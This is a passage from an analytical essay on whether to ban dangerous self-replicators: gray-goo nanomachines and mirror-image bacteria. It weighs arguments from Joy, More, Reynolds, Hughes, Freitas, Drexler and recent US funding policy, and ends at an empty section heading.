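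The government disputes this. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a summary by the federal agency for health emergencies, describes the policy as a "single, clear standard" that replaces several complex and subjective ones. Officials expect independent review to restore public trust and do not intend to impede basic research or the development of essential medical products. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, Bhattacharya (2026) presented the ban as keeping a promise to the public to oversee NIH's research more strictly.

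The claim of clarity has some merit, because the earlier rules had accumulated over more than a decade and left much to the agencies that funded the work. But it is premature while nobody has published the guidance a tuberculosis researcher would need to know which experiments are allowed.

Most of these objections have little force against the footnote on mirror organisms. Researchers will not unexpectedly create a mirror bacterium during a tuberculosis experiment, and no mirror-life project was under way for NIH to interrupt. A funder concerned only with mirror organisms could write a short rule and avoid nearly all of this controversy. The White House instead placed the rule inside a contentious policy on pathogens, so a later administration that scrapped the policy to help tuberculosis researchers could unintentionally remove the ban on mirror organisms too.

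### Private and foreign funders

The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, an American philanthropy, has refused to fund the creation of mirror life. This is useful because the federal policy does not stop private foundations from funding what the government will not. UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public research funder, has taken the milder step of issuing guidance.

A flat refusal is easier to apply than guidance. Applicants know the answer before they spend months on a proposal, and an impressive proposal cannot persuade reviewers to make an exception. Guidance gives reviewers more freedom to support useful research on mirror molecules, but different panels may disagree about which projects to refuse. If funders' rules differ, a researcher can take a rejected project to the most permissive funder.

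Dangerous research is harder to prevent across borders. According to Huxiu, the US policy bars federal funding for life sciences research in countries of concern, which include China. The ban is meant to keep the government from paying for dangerous work it cannot supervise, but it also means the government cannot influence laboratories in those countries by threatening to withdraw grants. The policy encourages other countries to end dangerous gain-of-function research, regardless of who funds it. In China, where public funders have supported work on mirror-image biology, that decision belongs to the Chinese government and its funding agencies.

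## The case against bans in advance

Laws, guidelines, agreements and funding rules all aim to stop a dangerous self-replicator before anyone builds one. In the early 2000s, several writers argued that such early bans would do more harm than good. They were answering Bill Joy's *Wired* essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us".

Joy (2000) thought that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics posed a danger that nuclear weapons did not, because their products might copy themselves. Companies were developing these technologies for profit, and anyone could copy the knowledge. Joy considered two ways to escape the danger. People could leave Earth, but most would stay behind. People could also build the artificial immune system that Drexler had proposed for the biosphere, but it might attack the biosphere itself. Joy therefore favored relinquishment, which means giving up research because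 of what it might lead to, and wanted to hold back the most dangerous technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

He was vague about how much people should give up. He thought rice engineered to contain vitamin A was probably good, so he can't have meant all genetic engineering. But he named three whole fields as dangerous without listing any experiments to avoid, and most of his critics thought he meant giving up the fields entirely.

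ETC Group's *The Big Down* (2003) made more definite demands. The group, a Canadian organization that campaigned against genetically modified crops, wanted governments to immediately halt commercial production of new nanomaterials. These were mostly very fine particles that were already on sale and could not copy themselves. It also wrote that molecular manufacturing "must not proceed—even in the laboratory" until society had understood and assessed it. Semiconductor Digest (2003) reported this as a proposal to shut down all research and development in the area. ETC Group later called for a ban on self-assembling nanomaterials as well.

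### Why a ban might make things worse

Freitas and Merkle argued that blocking research on molecular nanotechnology would make the world more dangerous. They expected any attempt to fail and to slow defensive work by responsible groups most, because those groups would obey. Suppose ten laboratories could do the research, and nine are willing to work on defenses while the tenth wants a weapon. If only the nine obey a ban, the tenth builds its weapon and nobody has a defense against it.

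At first, Joy rejected the defenses too. In late 2000 he called a shield against runaway nanomachines "outlandishly dangerous". By late 2003, according to Freitas and Merkle, he wanted to "do whatever we can to give the good guys a head start", which is close to their own position.

The law professor Glenn Reynolds wrote that German missiles fell on London as a result of Britain's 1875 ban on private experiments with explosives and rockets. This example is less persuasive than it sounds, because the missiles came almost seventy years later, from military programs, and a ban on private experiments did not stop the British army from developing rockets.

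The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a research and advocacy group, gave a similar warning in a reply to the ETC Group published by Nanotechnology Now. It expected that a worldwide shutdown would drive research underground and perhaps create a black market.

The most detailed account of how a ban would fail comes from Reynolds (2003), in *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy*. He saw four problems:

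- **Definition.** A ban on assemblers alone, the tiny machines that would build things molecule by molecule, would permit a great deal of research that leads to them. A broader ban would take in computer chip manufacturing and much of biotechnology.
- **Concealment.** Researchers worked with computers and scanning microscopes, which laboratories often built for themselves. Telltale equipment would appear only once the technology was well advanced, when a ban would no longer be credible.
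- **Bureaucracy.** Anyone working near the forbidden area would need approval first, which would slow honest researchers without catching those who hid.
- **Perfection.** A ban that stopped 99.999 percent of the research might still miss a few projects in rogue states, which would then have a monopoly.

Reynolds's argument that a ban must be perfect to work is weaker than he thought. One determined group could also ignore the licensing rules he preferred, and a ban that leaves fewer projects running leaves fewer chances of disaster. A ban on a whole field is unusually risky because those who obey it lose the means of defense. This objection to bans is therefore only as strong as the claim that working on a technology helps people defend against it. That claim is plausible for nanomachines, because the monitoring robots that Freitas imagined would be products of molecular nanotechnology. It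 is much less plausible for mirror bacteria, because a country that had grown its own would be little better at clearing another country's from the soil.

### The cost of going without

The philosopher Max More thought relinquishment was immoral as well as unworkable. In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (Extropy Institute, 2000), a reply published a month after Joy's essay, he compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that people should believe in God because belief requires little sacrifice and disbelief risks eternal damnation. In More's view, Joy similarly treated relinquishment as a small sacrifice to guard against extinction, when it would mean giving up treatments for cancer, heart disease, Parkinson's disease and perhaps aging.

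To take invented numbers, if a ban delayed medicines that would save a million lives a year by five years, five million lives would be lost. Cutting the chance of extinction by one in 1,600 would save the same number on average, counting only the eight billion people now alive and not future generations. Joy cited the philosopher John Leslie's estimate that the risk of human extinction is at least 30 percent. A ban that removed a hundredth of that risk would save, on average, nearly five times as many lives as were lost through the delay.

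More would reply that a ban would remove none of the risk. He put the chance of worldwide relinquishment at practically zero, and thought that partial relinquishment would disarm responsible people and leave the technology to the rest. The disagreement is mainly about whether a ban would work, but it is partly about values, since More wrote that relinquishment might be wrong even if it improved the odds of survival. He valued the search for knowledge and the effort to overcome human limits above safety.

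More developed the point about hidden harms in a 2005 lecture, which appeared in *The Journal of Geoethical Nanotechnology* alongside papers by Hughes, Mulhall and colleagues (2006). He expected regulators to be too cautious because approving a harmful drug may put them on the front page, while blocking a useful one usually draws no complaints, since the patients it would have helped never find out.

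His example was thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects. He wrote that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved it and suffered for the mistake, but the agency's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, refused to approve it for sale in the early 1960s, and President Kennedy gave her a medal. This still fits his claim that the public rewards caution, though in this case the caution was right.

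Max More also objected that precautionary rules keep people from learning by experiment. This is a good argument about most drugs and machines, because a failed trial harms a limited number of people and later designers can learn from it. The argument fails for a replicator that could escape the trial and survive outdoors, because the harm might not stay limited.

### Secrecy, light regulation or world inspectors

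Reynolds compared prohibition with two other futures. In one, governments would confine nanotechnology to classified military programs. They could attract researchers with secret funding, restrict exports and pass a law like the US Atomic Energy Act, under which some information is "born classified", or secret from the moment anyone discovers it. He saw why this approach would appeal to military planners and thought it might work for a while.

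But secrecy on that scale produces absurd results. In 1953 a scientist who had left the American atomic program asked the Atomic Energy Commission for a secure safe to lock up weapons calculations he had made on his own. He had no security clearance, so making them had been illegal. Reynolds expected worse trouble with nanotechnology, because more people understood the science and experiments cost less. Secret programs also get less outside scrutiny, which could make their products more dangerous. The public would either lose the medical benefits or depend on the Pentagon for them.

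Reynolds preferred open civilian research with modest regulation, modeled on the rules for recombinant DNA. Laboratories would have to contain their replicators and, as in the Foresight Guidelines he had helped draft, build them so that they could not reproduce in the wild. Only licensed professionals would work with the riskiest devices. Export controls and professional ethics would provide much of the remaining protection. He credited the same approach in biotechnology with preventing misuse, keeping the public's confidence and allowing a new industry to grow.

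He favored mild rules partly because officials often fail to enforce harsh ones. Drawing on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, he noted that American law on toxic substances in the workplace was so strict that the responsible agency had regulated only ten of them.

The sociologist James Hughes wanted far stronger controls. In *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* (2007), he agreed with Joy that self-replicating technologies could be catastrophic, but thought governments would never give up technologies that also cure diseases and create wealth. Some of the same research could protect people from natural threats such as new epidemics and asteroids. Hughes therefore proposed international agencies that would inspect laboratories, use the satellite surveillance Freitas had recommended, and run automated systems to watch computer networks for dangerous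 AI. Countries that refused to cooperate would face economic sanctions and, if necessary, military force. A tax on the companies that profit from the technologies would pay for defensive research.

This proposal has the same weakness that Hughes finds in Joy's. It depends on governments and companies opening their laboratories to inspectors, which they have resisted for decades. Hughes wrote that the United States withdrew from the Biological Weapons Convention in 2001 for this reason. In fact, it stayed in the treaty but rejected a draft inspection system. That is more awkward for Hughes's case, because a government that had accepted a ban on biological weapons still refused inspectors.

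### A field, a method or a product

These writers disagree less than their language suggests. Freitas and Merkle reject a ban on molecular nanotechnology, but on the same page they call for a law against its most dangerous products. They quote Chris Phoenix and Drexler, who wrote in 2004 that building anything like a dangerous self-replicating nanomachine "can and should be prohibited". Where a safer route exists, More allowed for "fine-grained voluntary relinquishment" of inherently dangerous means. Reynolds accepted that a moratorium on specific aspects of nanotechnology might be right one day. His safety rule, if a regulator enforced it, would already outlaw any replicator that could multiply outdoors.

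Joy had a narrower ban in mind than his critics assumed. He admired the Biological Weapons Convention, which forbids weapons but leaves microbiology legal. Much of the disagreement arose because people argued about "a ban" without first agreeing whether it would cover a field, a method or a product.

Nearly every objection applies fully to a ban on an entire field, such as molecular nanotechnology. Such a ban sacrifices the field's benefits, weakens defenses, and gives thousands of people a reason to evade it. Its one advantage is that it leaves less permitted work that forbidden work could resemble, a resemblance that Joy observed makes compliance harder to check. That would help little with nanotechnology, because a secret project could pass as electronics or biology.

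The ETC Group's call for a moratorium, which Lifeboat Foundation reproduced, targeted research into two methods, molecular self-assembly and self-replication. The main difficulty is defining these methods, because the call's wording would also cover growing crystals and culturing bacteria. The benefits lost depend on whether another method can make the same things. If it can, More's argument about forgone cures is much weaker.

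The argument from cures applies to a ban on a product, here the dangerous self-replicator itself, only if the product can do something valuable that nothing else can. Defensive research can continue under such a ban, since building a detector for runaway machines doesn't require releasing one. Freitas and Merkle compare this with aviation, where anyone may fly a kite but treaties restrict intercontinental missiles.

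A product ban could still be broken in secret, and a single violator might be enough to defeat it. Reynolds raised another problem about assemblers that applies to any narrow ban. If all the research up to the final step stays legal, a group can do most of the work openly and only the last part in secret.

### Rules for things that do not exist

The MIT computer scientist Michael Dertouzos doubted that anyone could judge a technology before it exists, as Bill Joy wanted people to do. In remarks excerpted in Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, he pointed out that people still cannot say whether cars have been good for society on balance.

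Early rules tend to have gaps. Britain's embryo law left out cloning, and Freitas's proposed moratorium left out mirror bacteria. But without those rules the gaps would have been at least as large. A rule that is too narrow does harm mainly because it may make people complacent. A rule that is too broad stops useful work, and rules that cover a field or a method are much more likely to be too broad.

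Dertouzos was also asking for a harder judgment than a product ban requires. Judging cars means weighing many good and bad effects, but nobody needs a full account of nanotechnology to decide against a machine that would eat the biosphere. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, in a passage that Freitas and Merkle reprint, listed five capabilities that gray goo would have to combine: traveling through the environment, protecting itself with a shell, carrying and reading its own blueprints, breaking down whatever chemicals it finds, and building copies from them. Before anyone knew how to combine all five, a law could forbid doing so and still allow a factory that only builds. The law would need to define its terms carefully, including whether drifting on the wind counts as traveling.

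Legislators who wait will know more, but they will probably face more opposition. Joy illustrated this with the atomic bomb. Fear that Hitler would build one first drove the American project, yet the work continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first test. Some physicists thought it should stop, but Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory, argued for continuing. Joy suspected that the project's momentum mattered more than Oppenheimer's stated reasons.

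The ETC Group's two demands show how much the effect of a ban depends on its timing. By the group's own figures, the market for nanoscale technologies was already worth about $45 billion, and one company had made 200 metric tons of nanomaterials in 2000, so halting production would have hurt many businesses. But the group knew of only one company, Zyvex, that worked solely on molecular manufacturing. A ban on gray goo alone would have sacrificed even less, since the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology judged that gray goo had essentially no military or commercial value.

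Reynolds agreed that new technologies are politically easier to regulate than established ones, but he saw a danger in this. Strict rules for new cars, for example, can keep older, dirtier cars on the road longer. This problem does not arise with dangerous self-replicators, because people are not already using an older, more harmful version. Hughes opposed relinquishment but still wanted his system of inspection in place "before the threats emerge".

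Governments can sometimes give up a weapon they already have, as the United States did when it renounced biological weapons. Joy thought it did so because such weapons were expensive to develop but easy for others to copy. Acting early also has a drawback, because few legislators see any urgency in banning a machine that no company or army wants, even though few people oppose the ban. Seven years after Joy's essay, Hughes judged that it had done little to change policy.

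## Does manufacturing need self-replicating machines?

A ban on dangerous self-replicating nanomachines would be costly if cheap manufacturing depended on them. Many people expected manufacturing to need them, an idea that goes back to Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. The book described "replicating assemblers", tiny machines that would build products molecule by molecule and also build copies of themselves.

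Manufacturing seemed to need self-replicating machines because a single machine would be so slow. The machine Drexler described handles a million atoms a second, and a kilogram of diamond contains about 5 × 10^25 atoms, so one machine working alone would need about 1.6 trillion years to make a kilogram. A useful factory therefore needs an enormous number of machines, and bacteria reach such numbers by copying themselves.

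Even then, Drexler did not think industry needed machines that could live outdoors. In a letter for the book's anniversary edition, *Engines of Creation 2.0* (Drexler, 2006), he recalled explaining that sensibly designed assemblers would depend on specially prepared materials and so be "useful but harmless". Popular accounts left out that condition. By 1992 he had abandoned the small replicators because further study had convinced him they would be needlessly complex and inefficient. His technical book *Nanosystems* described desktop-sized factories instead.

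Drexler had a motive for playing down gray goo, since he thought fear of it had made molecular manufacturing taboo in the United States for a decade. But he published the factory design eight years before Joy's essay, so he did not invent it as a response.

### Tools that make other tools

"Safe Exponential Manufacturing" (June 2004), by Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, and Drexler, sets out the newer view that a manufacturing system can multiply its own capacity quickly without containing any machine that copies itself. Foresight Institute's *Drexler Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004), which reprints the paper's abstract, compares this with industrial history. People used blacksmiths' tools to make better tools, and eventually automated factories, without any hammer making another hammer by itself.

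Freitas and Merkle describe a scheme of this kind, called exponential assembly. Two surfaces face each other, and a robotic arm on one builds another arm from parts that people made in advance. The two arms then build two more, the four build another four, and so on until arms cover both surfaces. Power and control signals come from outside throughout.

If every arm builds one new arm per round, one arm becomes 2^30, or about 1.07 billion, after thirty rounds. At an hour a round, that takes thirty hours, whereas a single arm building all the others would need more than 120,000 years. But none of these arms can copy itself alone. Growth stops at 1,024 arms if the operator cuts the power after ten rounds, and at 5,001 if the operator delivers only 5,000 sets of parts.

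Phoenix had worked out in 2003 how such machines might fit together in a nanofactory, a fixed factory of molecular-scale machines that makes products under outside control. According to Freitas and Merkle, each of its fabricators makes a block 200 nanometers wide, about its own size. Larger robotic arms join eight blocks into one twice as wide, and further stages repeat the step. After 19 doublings, the block is 10.5 centimeters wide and contains 8^19 (roughly 140 million billion) of the original blocks.

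A fabricator in this design doesn't need the abilities that make a replicator dangerous. It doesn't need to move about, because the factory carries its product away, or to forage, because a cooling fluid brings it dissolved raw material. Nor does it need a stored blueprint, because the factory's computers send it instructions. A machine removed from the factory would be, in Foresight Institute's words, "as inert as a light bulb pulled from its socket". Adding any of these abilities would take up space and slow production.

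In a talk, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2006) accepted that manufacturing does not require self-replication but said that such systems still have it "hidden within". Phoenix's design supports his point. A tabletop nanofactory weighing 10 kilograms or less might duplicate itself in as little as twelve hours. At that rate, thirty doublings would take fifteen days and produce about a billion factories.

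Those factories would weigh up to ten million metric tons, though, and people would have to deliver at least that much purified feedstock, along with electricity and cooling. So Phoenix and Drexler's claim holds for *autonomous* self-replication, the kind they name in their abstract, but not for every system that can produce another of its kind. A law that banned "self-replicating machines" might outlaw the nanofactory too, and so hinder manufacturing.

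### What a runaway replicator would need

The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology listed five capabilities that gray goo would need. A factory has only one of them in full, the ability to build, so it is far from being a runaway machine.

| Capability | In a runaway replicator | In a nanofactory |
|---|---|---|
| Mobility | Travels to new material | Sits on a table |
| Shell | Keeps out stray chemicals and ultraviolet light | The factory's casing protects all the machines at once |
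| Control | Carries complete blueprints and a computer to read them | Outside instructions |
| Metabolism | Breaks down whatever chemicals it finds | Prepared feedstock |
| Fabrication | Builds a whole copy | Builds blocks, which larger machines join |

Some of Freitas's calculations suggest how hard it would be to fit the other four into one tiny device. He considered a machine that drifts in the air and lives on sunlight and carbon dioxide. Its working core could be about 59 nanometers in radius, but it would need a graphite shield about 215 nanometers thick to survive ultraviolet light long enough to make 64 offspring. The shield would take up roughly 99 percent of the machine's volume. A machine that ate living matter would instead run short of sulfur, because the designs of the time used much more of it than organisms contain. Waiting for sulfur could make replication up to 41 times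 slower.

An engineer trying to build a better factory would have no reason to solve these problems, and solving one of them by luck would not be enough. This is why the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology saw "absolutely no risk" that people developing molecular manufacturing would create gray goo by accident. The argument is good, though "absolutely" is too strong for a technology that nobody has built. Kurzweil similarly argued that nobody would build a massively destructive replicator by accident, just as nobody would build an atomic bomb by accident.

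In *An Interview with Bill Joy* (2000), Joy told Casey Walker that he worried less about a megalomaniac than about "some sort of normal business venture" with a disastrous and unforeseen outcome. This fear would be reasonable if ordinary businesses relied on replicators that were one mutation away from surviving outdoors, but much less so if they rely on factories whose parts stop working when unplugged.

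The remaining concern is people who would build a dangerous self-replicator deliberately. Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, wrote that there is "no incentive" to do the difficult engineering, but he mainly meant financial incentives. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology thought gray goo could be useful for blackmail, and that irresponsible hobbyists might release it for the challenge. Freitas and Merkle add the example of an Austrian programmer named Mario, who in 2003 put a program online that writes computer viruses to order. It displays a stern warning that spreading the viruses is illegal. Anyone could download it, and it had no obvious commercial purpose.

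### What a ban would cost industry

If manufacturers have no use for a runaway replicator, a law against building one wouldn't hinder them. Phoenix and Drexler drew this conclusion, calling for a prohibition in the same abstract where they declared self-replication unnecessary. The Foresight Guidelines of October 2004 also called for factories without self-replicating machines.

The law would also be easier to enforce in one respect, because investigators would not need to prove what a company meant to do with the machine it had built. A country that builds centrifuges to enrich uranium can say, perhaps truthfully, that it wants fuel for power stations. A company would have no comparable excuse for building a microscopic machine that has a weatherproof shell, carries a full set of its own blueprints and can digest leaves.

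This argument's weak point is that it compares two machines nobody has built. Open Philanthropy, a funder now called Coefficient Giving, found little consensus on whether anyone could develop atomically precise manufacturing. The funder was also highly uncertain whether gray goo is possible, but agreed that someone would have to design it deliberately. The National Research Council's 2006 review, which Drexler welcomed as the first competent official look at the subject, concluded that properties such as error rates and speed "can be calculated in theory, but not predicted with confidence".

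Nanofactories might fail, and small self-copying assemblers might turn out to be the only practical route. Manufacturers would then need replicators, but they could use the kind Drexler described in 1986, which copies itself only in a vat of prepared chemicals. A ban on machines that can copy themselves outdoors would allow this kind, so it would do little harm to manufacturing even if nanofactories failed. Working nanofactories would make the ban much easier to enforce, though, because inspectors would not have to distinguish replicators that need the vat from those that can copy themselves outdoors.

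A ban on self-replicators would not prevent the use of a nanofactory to make weapons that do not replicate. Phoenix and Drexler considered such weapons a more serious danger, and expected them to be easier to build and to attract more investment. Phoenix and Treder (2003), in *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology*, wrote that a controlled nanofactory "would pose no inherent danger", but this depends on who controls it and what they make with it.

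### Machines that fight replicators

Defense against a runaway replicator is the most serious possible exception, because defenders might seem to need machines that multiply just as fast. Freitas thought they would do better with machines that do not multiply, provided they made enough of them in advance. A defensive machine that doesn't copy itself can spend all its time attacking, and disabling a complex machine usually takes much less material and energy than building one.

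He expressed this as a ratio. To keep a population of replicators from growing, the defenders need a total mass of at least

*M*(defenders) = (*t*(destroy) / *t*(copy)) × *M*(replicators),

where *t*(destroy) is the time a defender takes to find and disable one replicator, and *t*(copy) is the time a replicator takes to copy itself. If those times are 10 seconds and 1,000 seconds, one ton of defenders can hold a hundred tons of replicators steady. Delay is expensive, however. After ten more doublings, which take less than three hours at this speed, the defenders need about a thousand times as much mass.

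Freitas estimated that the airborne machines, starting from one device, might block 1 percent of the world's sunlight after 1.85 days and nearly all of it about three and a half hours later. He proposed to catch them with robots that drag a very fine net through the air. About 88,000 metric tons of robots could sweep the whole atmosphere in a day if people launched 88 kilograms from each of a million sites, roughly one per town. The sweep would be too slow to prevent the darkness, but by then the lack of sunlight would have ended the replicators' exponential growth, so the nets could catch up.

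None of these robots needs to copy itself, because factories could make them. At the speed Phoenix estimated, one tabletop nanofactory would take 66 hours to make the 88 kilograms of robots for a town. The replicators could darken the sky in less time than that, which is a good reason to keep a stock of robots ready.

Joy objected that the defenses could be as bad as the attack. In *Wired* (2000), he wrote of Drexler's proposed immune system that "nothing could prevent it from developing autoimmune problems" and attacking the biosphere. This is a strong objection to an immune system that replicates, because one that attacked living cells by mistake would itself be a runaway replicator. The objection is weaker against Freitas's robots, which do not replicate. The damage from a mistake would depend on how many robots people had launched, and that number can only fall after launch.

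The damage could still be very large. Freitas's nets would pass through air full of insects and birds, and he acknowledged the need for plans to protect them. His other proposal, to send robots into every plant and animal cell about once a year, would create far more opportunities for recognition errors to cause harm. Freitas wanted research on how defensive machines could tell friend from foe before anyone built them. Joy also told Walker that a defense against engineered viruses would have to stop every one, including new kinds. He thought this was impossible, and making the defenders sterile does not solve that problem.

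Kurzweil debated the question with Freitas and accepted that defenses that could not replicate would work at first. He expected them to fail eventually as hostile machines became more intelligent, and pointed out that the human immune system replicates. But immune cells multiply inside the body, using nutrients the body supplies, and die soon after leaving it. Defensive machines could likewise multiply in guarded depots, using prepared materials, and be deployed without the ability to copy themselves.

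The hardest case is an enemy that has spread too widely for any depot to supply enough defenders. A machine that multiplied by feeding on the enemy might then be the only one able to keep up, and it would have to replicate in the open. This is an exception, but it arises only after somebody has broken the ban and the prepared stocks have failed. Building such a machine beforehand would create the danger that the ban is supposed to prevent.

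### Factories in space

Self-copying factories make much more commercial sense away from Earth, because launching material is expensive. A 1980 NASA summer study, whose proceedings Freitas co-edited, designed a factory that would start as a 100-ton seed on the moon and copy itself from lunar soil in about a year. Unlike a tabletop nanofactory, it would have to find its own materials and energy. Operators on Earth might still control it, since a radio signal takes under three seconds to reach the moon and return. The "von Neumann probes" that Joy mentions in *Wired*, which would copy themselves as they travel from star to star, would have to carry their own instructions.

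Space factories need to replicate in an open environment, but one without life. Machines built for vacuum and lunar dust might not work in rain and air. A law could adopt Dyson's distinction between Earth and space by forbidding replicators that can operate in Earth's environment and licensing those that work only beyond it. Freitas's proposed moratorium on "autonomous foraging replicators" made no such distinction and would have covered a lunar factory.

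The license would have to control testing. Freitas also considered machines on Earth that are made from the common elements in rock and powered by sunlight, much like a miniature lunar factory. If they covered all the land, they could match the combined mass of all living things in about 2.6 years, by which time they would have converted the top centimeter of the continents. So engineers would have to test a small version of the factory in a sealed chamber or on the moon.

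### Research on artificial life

Scientists who study the origin of life or evolution want replicators so they can study replication itself. Most of them can work with software or with chemicals in a flask. Even the moratorium that Freitas proposed exempted simulations. Joy cites a 1996 report of a protein, 32 amino acids long, that speeds up its own replication. It can do this only when chemists supply the fragments, so it can't escape and spread.

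Flask experiments and simulations cannot settle how an artificial replicator would fare among wild organisms. A biologist could have an innocent reason to build one, which is curiosity about this question, and the ban would prevent that experiment. But the experiment consists of releasing a self-replicator to see whether it spreads, and if it does, the biologist may be unable to stop it.

Experiments in which physical machines evolve are harder to classify. The researcher may supply all the parts and intend nothing dangerous, but selection favors any variant that needs fewer supplies. Freitas named such experiments as a possible source of a machine that could consume the biosphere. Researchers can reduce this risk by evolving designs in software and building only those they have examined, or by making every machine depend on a part that it cannot make. With either precaution, they can still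 study evolution without building a machine that can copy itself outdoors.

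## Does science or medicine need living mirror organisms?

Nanotechnologists could give up self-replicating machines fairly easily because they had a design for a factory that didn't need them. Biologists would find this harder because living cells are the cheapest available way to make proteins. Companies make insulin in bacteria for that reason, and a company that wanted large amounts of mirror protein might reasonably want mirror bacteria.

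### Why mirror molecules make good medicines

Peptide drugs often don't last long in the body because enzymes called proteases cut them up and the immune system may learn to recognize them. Proteases can't cut a mirror-image protein because its shape keeps them from gripping it. Michael Kay, a University of Utah biochemist who co-wrote the 2024 warning, recalls in Undark's *Reflecting on the Risks of ‘Mirror Life’* (2025) that Stephen Kent and colleagues demonstrated this when Kay was starting graduate school. Kay's laboratory now designs mirror peptides against Nipah and Hendra, two closely related and very lethal viruses.

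Parsabiv, a drug already on the market for the hormone disorder secondary hyperparathyroidism, contains seven mirror amino acids, according to the paper *Mirror-Peptidizer*. Zhu (2025), in *Should research on mirror-image molecular biology be stopped?*, counts dozens of mirror peptides, DNA and RNA molecules in development for cancer, infections and other diseases. Mirror molecules also have uses outside medicine. Mirror glucose tastes sweet but provides no calories, and mirror enzymes might break down plastic without decaying quickly themselves.

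None of these uses requires a living organism, and the proposed bans would allow them because the molecules cannot multiply or evolve. The molecules could still cause ordinary chemical harm. Imperiale and Casadevall (2026), in *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, want researchers to watch for long-term effects, because very stable molecules might build up in the body or the environment. Regulators already deal with such problems with other drugs and chemicals.

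At a meeting on antiviral drugs that Kay attended in spring 2024, the dinner conversation turned to engineering a mirror bacterium, which could make larger mirror-image drugs at lower cost. But these drugs are useful because enzymes and immune cells mostly ignore them, and a bacterium that was ignored in the same way could be a uniquely dangerous pathogen.

### Cheaper mirror drugs

The best argument for making mirror bacteria is that they could produce mirror proteins cheaply. Ordinary cells cannot make these proteins because their ribosomes, which string amino acids together, cannot build proteins from mirror amino acids. *Chemical Synthesis of Mirror-Image Proteins Reveals Chirality-Dependent Cellular Uptake* describes chemical synthesis as the only way to obtain them.

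Longer proteins are harder to make chemically. Suppose that each step in building a chain works 99 percent of the time. A 30-step chain then comes out right 74 percent of the time (0.99^30), but a 300-step chain comes out right only 5 percent of the time. Chemists have ways to reduce these losses, but long chains remain slow to make. Zhu's group spent nearly four years on a mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids, the longest reported by September 2025.

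How much medicine would lose from a ban therefore depends on how large the useful drugs turn out to be. A drug the size of Parsabiv can be made without a bacterium. An antibody has more than a thousand amino acids, and mirror bacteria might eventually be a much cheaper way to make a mirror protein that large. That possible saving is the most substantial thing medicine would give up.

Even that loss may shrink. Kay points out that better chemical synthesis would make a mirror cell easier to build but also less useful, since chemists could make the proteins directly. A mirror ribosome working outside any cell might also produce mirror proteins efficiently. Undark gives Kay's view that one could exist within a decade. Zhu, whose group has worked on a simplified version since 2016, is still years from finishing and expects it to make only short peptides and proteins of around 300 amino acids.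 (Whether anyone should build a mirror ribosome is a separate dispute.)

Mirror drugs are hard to discover as well as to manufacture. Researchers have developed only a few mirror peptides in nearly thirty years of searching, according to *Mirror-Peptidizer*. The usual search starts with a mirror copy of the protein the drug should attach to. Researchers look for ordinary peptides that stick to the copy, then make the mirror image of the best one, which by symmetry will stick to the real protein. Mirror bacteria could supply the copies, but the paper's software searches on a computer and doesn't need a copy.

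The cost of containment would also reduce any savings for a company that had already spent hundreds of millions of dollars creating mirror bacteria. Imperiale and Casadevall doubt that making commercial quantities of protein in a laboratory with the highest level of containment would be practical. They apply three tests to hazardous research, asking whether it addresses a problem that people must solve to protect humanity from a serious threat, whether suitable experts have weighed it, and whether researchers can minimize its risks. They think most mirror molecules largely pass. Mirror organisms fail the first test because safer methods could provide the same proteins, and it is unclear whether anyone could minimize the organisms' risks.

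### Production strains that viruses cannot infect

Viruses can ruin a whole tank of bacteria in a factory, but they could not infect a mirror strain. The Week (2025) quotes *The Guardian*'s suggestion that mirror microbes could therefore make such factories "more resistant to contamination".

The benefit is narrow. A mirror bacterium would make mirror proteins, so it could not replace the bacteria that make ordinary insulin. It would be useful mainly for making mirror products and simple chemicals without handedness, such as ethanol. Stray ordinary bacteria could still contaminate the tank by eating any nutrients that have no handedness.

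Manufacturers can already deal with viral contamination by sterilizing equipment and keeping backup cultures. Biologists have also altered the genetic code of ordinary *E. coli* so that a wide range of viruses cannot multiply in it. Those strains need careful handling too, but predators and immune systems can still recognize them. Cell-free processes have no cells for a virus to infect. Mirror bacteria would offer factories the convenience of protection against every natural virus at once, but the same protection would help an escaped strain spread.

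### The origin of life's handedness

Nobody knows why life uses left-handed amino acids and right-handed sugars. A mirror organism might help show whether this is an accident or the result of a deeper physical law, according to *Слишком опасно* (2026), by the Russian news agency RIA Novosti.

It is hard to see why science or medicine would need living mirror organisms. A mirror cell that grew normally would confirm what chemists already expect, that life works equally well in either mirror-image form. It would not show how life came to use one form rather than the other about four billion years ago. The weak nuclear force gives mirror-image molecules slightly different energies, but the difference is far too small to detect by watching bacteria grow.

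At a September 2025 workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), the NASA scientist Lynn Rothschild described amino acids from the asteroid Bennu that were a mixture of left- and right-handed forms. The Murchison meteorite, by contrast, carried unusual amino acids that might have tipped the early Earth toward the left-handed kind. Laboratory experiments suggest that left-handed amino acids favor right-handed sugars. Researchers can study all of this with molecules alone.

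Biologists could also look for natural mirror microbes. By one estimate, they cannot grow 99 percent of microbes in the laboratory. Imperiale and Casadevall wonder whether some of these fail to grow because they need mirror nutrients, though they have no evidence that any do. Finding a natural mirror microbe would reveal more about the history of life than building one, and would suggest that the living world can cope with at least some mirror organisms.

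A ban would still be a loss to science. Adamala told *The New York Times* that with a mirror cell "we would have made a second tree of life". Adamala and Glass write in *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn* that they had also hoped to study life with less interference from ordinary molecules. Minimal cells, which have only the genes they need to live in a laboratory, offer some of the same simplicity and cannot survive outside the laboratory. Adamala and Glass now doubt that mirror life has any unique benefit, and write that curiosity is "not a good enough reason" to create it.

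### Living medicines and vaccine carriers

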